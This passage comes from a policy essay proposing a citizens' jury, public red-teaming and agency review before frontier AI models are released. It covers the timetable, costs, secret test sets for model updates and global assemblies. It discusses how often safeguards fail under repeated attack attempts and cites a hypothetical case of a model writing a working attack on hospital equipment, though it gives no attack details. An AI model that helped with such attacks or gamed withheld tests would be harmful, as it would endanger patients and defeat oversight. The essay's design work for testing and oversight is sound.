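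On the second weekend, the jurors hear from the developer, its critics, a hospital that wants to use the model and a patient whom an attack could kill. An oversight group with members from both sides checks the list of witnesses. On the third weekend, the jurors discuss the evidence, vote on each recommendation and write their reasons. The report includes the votes and any minority view. Specialists diagnose the faults, and jurors judge what is tolerable. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* recommends a similar division of labour.

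The jurors' hardest task is to set a limit that someone can later check. Suppose they decide that the safeguards against helping with an attack should fail less than once in 100 attempts. Testers could support this with about 95% confidence by making 300 attempts without a failure, by the same calculation as for a sample of ordinary conversations.

But this is a poor limit. By the same arithmetic, a criminal who can make 300 attempts against safeguards that fail once in 100 has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A limit on effort would be better, for instance that no skilled tester should get a working attack in under 40 hours. A good expert witness would point this out, which is one reason for jurors to meet experts instead of filling in a survey.

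In this case, 31 of the 40 jurors might vote to let hospitals, water companies and similar bodies use the model for three months before anyone else, with the 40-hour limit as a condition of wider release. The other nine might prefer to refuse the application, arguing that criminals will steal access from a hospital within weeks. The agency would have to deal with that objection too.

### Stage three: an answer to everything

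The agency announces on the first day when it will decide, what it has the power to change and what it can't change. At the end it publishes the register and the jury's report with an answer beside each entry. Part of it might look like this:

| What the agency received | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finding 12 (details sealed): the model wrote a working attack on hospital equipment | Accepted | The developer must show that its new safeguards meet the 40-hour limit |
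| Finding 31: the model misreads safety warnings in a minority language | Accepted in part | The developer must warn users now and repair the fault within three months |
| Recommendation 1: hospitals and similar bodies get the model three months early | Accepted | They need time to repair their systems |
| Minority view: refuse the application | Rejected | Each body must register its users, and the agency will suspend access if it finds a theft |
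| Recommendation 5: ban employers from replacing technicians with the model | Rejected | The agency has no power over employment, and has sent the proposal to the labour ministry |

Six weeks later the jurors meet for a day to grade the answers, as the members of France's climate convention did. They can't reverse the decision, but their grades give journalists and members of parliament an informed opinion on whether the agency took the jury seriously.

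The agency's power to reject a jury's verdict is worth keeping, as long as every refusal is public. A binding verdict would remove the risk that the agency ignores the jury, and with it the backlash that Van Dijk and Lefevere found when a government rejected a panel's advice. But if the jury made a terrible mistake, voters would have nobody to remove from office. An agency that refused most of what its juries recommended, however, would soon find it hard to recruit new ones.

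As written, the design meets the five conditions for real input. The first condition, that the decision is still open, is the most likely to fail in practice, because a developer that has spent heavily on training will press hard for approval and the agency may not want to block a popular product.

### A twelve-week timetable

| Week | What happens |
|---|---|
| Before | The office recruits and trains the pool |
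| 1 | The developer applies. The agency publishes the decision date and what it can change. Pool members choose the affected groups |
| 2 | The groups and specialists write the challenges. Testers register. The office draws the jury |
| 3 and 4 | Volunteers, specialists and ordinary users test the model |
| 5 | Staff repeat the findings, the developer replies and the office publishes the register |
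| 6 | First jury weekend: training, test results and the wording of the question |
| 7 | Specialists run the extra tests that the jurors asked for |
| 8 | Second jury weekend: witnesses |
| 9 | Third jury weekend: discussion, votes and report |
| 10 and 11 | The agency drafts its answers. Elected representatives review the sealed findings |
| 12 | The agency publishes its decision |
| 18 | The jurors meet again to grade the answers |

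In November 2026, Amodei proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. The decision comes after 84 days, so it would fit within a 90-day period but not a 60-day one. If the period starts on a Monday, the sixtieth day is the Thursday before the jury votes.

The office could fit the process into 60 days. Writing standard challenges in advance for each type of model would save a week, dropping the jury's extra tests would save another, and halving the agency's three weeks would bring the total to eight and a half weeks. The extra tests would be the greatest loss, because they are the jurors' only chance to get new evidence.

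In the wording Lifland quotes, Amodei's waiting period would stop a company from using a much more capable new model to improve future models, but the company could still sell the new model on the first day. Fitting this process into the waiting period is therefore not enough. Its legal basis would be Amodei's separate proposal that government should be able to block releases, and the waiting period would run at the same time.

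It makes sense to start both clocks on the same day, because the test results bear on both decisions and what a company does with a model internally may matter more than whether the public can buy it. The agency could also ask the jury whether the developer has shown enough for the waiting period to end. Amodei would let a qualified agency extend the wait substantially, so a late verdict could still be useful.

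A wait of this length would slow the company less than it might seem. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate that repeated 60-day waits would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI) by about four months, because researchers would carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Lifland estimates that waits of 60 to 90 days would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so they don't confirm each other.

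Anthropic's 14-day wait is much shorter, and under the timetable above it would end before the first volunteer had used the model. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the gap between the 14 days and Amodei's own recommendation to competitive pressure on AI companies, and reports that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time.

Critics will say that 12 weeks is too long to keep a useful tool from hospitals. Delay does harm people, and the jury should hear from them. The agency should therefore use the full process only for large increases in ability, perhaps four times in two years, and decide routine applications itself. The process is also too slow for an emergency.

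### The cost, and who should pay it

Published costs for similar exercises vary widely. The American telecommunications panel of 1997 cost about $64,000, or roughly twice that in today's money. Climate Assembly UK, which committees of the House of Commons commissioned in 2019, had 108 members and a budget of about £520,000, or £4,800 a member. France's climate convention had 150 members and cost more than €5 million, or around €35,000 a member. At the British and French rates per member, a jury of 40 would cost about $250,000 to $1.6 million.

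The budget below allows $175 a day for each juror, close to the inflation-adjusted pay of the jurors who considered AI explanations in 2019. Lines without a comparison are estimates.

| Item | Basis | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the pool | 8,000 letters at $3, a training day for 400 people and $66,000 for staff, divided among four cases | $40,000 |
| Affected groups | 24 people for five days at $175 | $21,000 |
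| Prizes for volunteers | A third of Gray Swan's prize fund in October 2026 | $100,000 |
| Vetted specialists | 30 people for ten days at $1,000 | $300,000 |
| Trial of ordinary use | 1,000 people at $50 | $50,000 |
| Judging and repeating findings | 15 people for 15 days at $600 | $135,000 |
| Jurors' pay | 40 people for seven days at $175, including preparation | $49,000 |
| Jurors' travel and hotels | 40 people for six nights at $250 | $60,000 |
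| Facilitators, venues, childcare and oversight | Estimate | $190,000 |
| Secure site, insurance and legal advice | Estimate | $150,000 |
| Published answers, outside evaluation and follow-up meeting | Estimate | $105,000 |
| **Total** | | **$1,200,000** |

The jury accounts for about $300,000 of this, or $7,500 a juror, a little more per person than Climate Assembly UK and far less than the French convention. Testing costs twice as much as the jury, mainly because of the specialists. The true total could easily be 50% higher, since the secure site might cost far more than $150,000 if the agency had to build one. Even then, the process would cost far less than training a frontier model.

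Developers can afford to pay for such a process, but they shouldn't be able to choose what their money buys. DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance* reports that Claudia Chwalisz, who founded the non-profit, asked whether a consultation can ever be genuine oversight when the organisation it is meant to govern has commissioned it.

A levy on every company that trains frontier models would reduce this problem. Each company would pay a fixed sum into a common fund every year, whether or not it had an application pending, so none could punish a jury by withdrawing its money. Parliament would set the levy for five years at a time, because a yearly budget vote would leave the office as exposed to funding cuts as the Danish Board of Technology was in 2011.

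The independent office, rather than the agency, would spend the money, because an agency that both ran the test and made the decision might design the test to suit the decision it preferred. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) outlines a related idea, an expert group with its own resources to commission public deliberation on AI, including from existing citizens' assemblies. Commissioning deliberation would cost less in a country with a standing assembly, but an assembly chosen to discuss climate change may not be balanced on AI, for the reason Micha's results suggest.

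### When the model changes

Developers update their models constantly, so a permanent approval would soon mean little. A rule that applied only to new models would not have covered the GPT-4o update that OpenAI rolled back in April 2025, which changed an existing product.

The agency therefore approves one version of the model, with particular safeguards and for particular users. The office turns the register into a standard test and keeps half the items secret so that the developer can't train the model to pass them. For every update, the developer runs the open half and the office runs the secret half. If the update stays within the jury's limits, the developer can release it after giving notice. If the update breaks a limit, or gives the model an important new ability, the developer has to wait while the same jurors meet online for two evenings.

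The office should compare each update with the version that the jury heard about, not just with the previous one. If each update raised the failure rate by 10%, ten updates would multiply it by about 2.6 without any one of them causing alarm.

None of this works once the developer has published the model's weights. The jury should vote on publication separately, and the agency should require much stronger evidence before allowing publication.

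### People in other countries

A hospital in Kenya may be as exposed to the model as one in the country whose agency approves it, but the jury resembles only the approving country's population, and the agency answers only to that country's parliament.

The process can give people in other countries a say. Regulators there can run part of the public test in their own languages, as the partner institutes did in Singapore. Foreign hospitals can testify before the jury. The office can publish the register in several languages and share sealed findings with foreign agencies that agree to protect them. Each of those agencies can then make its own decision without repeating the test.

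But foreigners have no vote on the jury, and one country's approval may in practice decide the matter for other countries, especially if the model's weights become public. A country that imposes a 12-week process may also worry that foreign companies will overtake its own in that time. Two recent proposals start from the international problem instead.

### Landemore's global assembly on the pace of AI

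*Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) argues that randomly chosen citizens should help govern AI. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, returned to the idea in September 2026 with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments.

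The argument is about trust between rivals. Landemore and Tang compare the race among American companies, and the race between the United States and China, to Jean-Jacques Rousseau's stag hunt. A group of hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but if any of them leaves to catch a hare, the stag escapes. Every hunter prefers a share of the stag to a hare, so he leaves only if he doubts that the others will stay.

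Such an agreement is fragile because a small change in trust can decide whether a company keeps it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a company assigns a value of 3 to a joint slowdown, 2 to racing ahead, and 0 to slowing down while a rival races. It should slow down only if it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that all the others will. If there are six companies, and it thinks each of the other five is 90% likely to keep its word and decides independently, the chance that all five do is 59%, so it races. At 93% the chance is 70%, so it slows down.

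Landemore and Tang conclude that companies and governments need assurance more than coercion. Assurance requires verification that everyone is keeping to the agreed pace, and a witness all sides trust. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies, which could provide the verification. But if the companies engage the evaluators and set the thresholds themselves, the evaluations can't reassure a rival government.

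The global assembly would deal with the pace of the whole field, before companies have spent money on a particular model. A national jury couldn't do this, because a group of forty people in one country has no authority to slow down a laboratory in another, and their verdict does nothing to convince their own government that its rivals will slow down.

It is less clear whether ordinary citizens would be credible witnesses. The assembly's members would rely on evaluators for their facts, because they couldn't inspect a data centre themselves. A government that distrusts the evaluators has little reason to believe 100 citizens who got their facts from them. Some members would also live in countries where disagreeing with the government is dangerous, and other governments would discount what those members said.

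The comparison with a stag hunt may also be too hopeful. A company or government that thinks winning the race would give it a decisive and lasting advantage may value racing alone at 4. It would then race even if it were certain that everyone else would slow down. Better assurance would make things worse in that case, by confirming that nobody else was trying to win. Lifland also thinks international coordination is probably necessary, but allows that China's leaders may be determined to race whatever anyone offers them.

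Time is another problem. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026), Landemore wrote that a global, in-person process would be the right choice if there were a few years to spare, but that there may not be. The essay suggests starting with a consultation through ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI, which could produce a draft constitution for AI within months. People would improve the draft through online discussions, and local and national assemblies would lead up to a global assembly that could amend or replace the draft.

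Landemore acknowledges that the people who answered might not be representative, and that AI models could distort their answers when summarising them. The essay cites an investigation by *The Economist* which found that models' values are often more extreme than those of the average person in the 88 countries surveyed. Like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the result would not be enforceable in court, but governments would face some consequences for ignoring it.

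The two essays' proposals are also hard to combine, because the September assembly has to be independent of the AI companies, while the August consultation would run on their products and begin with their cooperation. A company that collected and summarised the public's first answers would strongly influence what the later assemblies discussed.

DemocracyNext doubts the value of global assemblies more generally, and in a paper written before the Paris AI summit of February 2025 it argued for engaging people locally and regionally instead. Chwalisz has since counted more than 150 examples of local AI governance, and thinks that local bodies often succeed where global ones stall because they know the context and people trust them. This argument is persuasive for decisions such as whether a school should use facial recognition, but no city can decide how fast companies train frontier models.

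A global assembly would be most useful for setting a few limits that national agencies could apply, such as which abilities should always trigger a public process. Governments would need to promise a response beforehand, or the assembly could end up like NanoJury UK on a much larger scale. A permanent Global Citizens' Assembly began in New York in September 2024 with backing from Brazil, Ireland and Vanuatu, according to Tech Policy Press' *Could a global citizens assembly rebalance the nationalist AI arms race*. The backers named in the article do not include the United States or China, the two countries with the most power over the pace of AI.

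### The Citizens' Track

The Citizens' Track is a campaign to add public deliberation to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss AI. People would meet in community assemblies to discuss how AI affects them, and their conclusions would feed into the Dialogue. The campaign's supporters include the Global Citizens' Assembly and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and Connected by Data is running it for now.

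The campaign launched a white paper in July 2026. According to the summary in the Social Science Research Council's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, AI governance without meaningful public engagement "will lack legitimacy and risk public backlash". Another aim of the white paper is to build communities' capacity to act, so that participants become allies for reform at home.

Unlike a national jury or a global lottery, a community assembly can meet almost anywhere at little cost, so a village whose language AI models handle badly can hold one without depending on a one-in-a-million chance of selection. Local groups might also act on what they learn without waiting for the UN, for instance by asking a clinic to stop using a chatbot.

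The Global Dialogue is a place for governments to talk. It can't approve or refuse a model, so the assemblies would have no particular decision to influence. The British lay panel on plant biotechnology had a similar problem in 1994. If hundreds of assemblies sent in reports, someone would have to reduce them to a few pages for diplomats, and that person would have more influence than any assembly. Communities with an active local organisation would take part more often than those without one.

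The campaign is still working out its methods. According to Citizens' Track on AI, it published recommendations for the next Global Dialogue at the end of July and held workshops in September to design a toolkit for community assemblies. It could reduce the first difficulty by getting governments to promise, before the assemblies meet, to answer the main recommendations in public. It could also send findings about a particular model to a national agency with the power to act on them. In the hypothetical case, a community assembly in Kenya could nominate challenges for the test and check in the register whether the developer had repaired the faults.

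### What an event held alone should claim

Most public red-teaming events will have no jury or agency behind them, but they are still worth holding if the company describes them accurately. For example, after a two-week event, it could publish this statement: "460 volunteers tested the model with its safeguards on and reported 26 flaws that our staff could reproduce. We have repaired 19 and list the other seven below. Nobody tested whether the model could help make biological weapons. We had already set the launch date, and nothing the volunteers found could have changed it."

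A hospital considering buying the model could use that statement to check whether the seven remaining flaws matter to its work, and to ask who tested the dangers that the volunteers didn't.

The company should not claim that the model is safe because 460 people found no other way to break it, or present the share of successful attacks as the model's failure rate in ordinary use. It should not call the volunteers representative unless it has compared them with the population. If it says that "the public helped decide" on the release, it should be able to name the question the public answered and the person who was required to reply.
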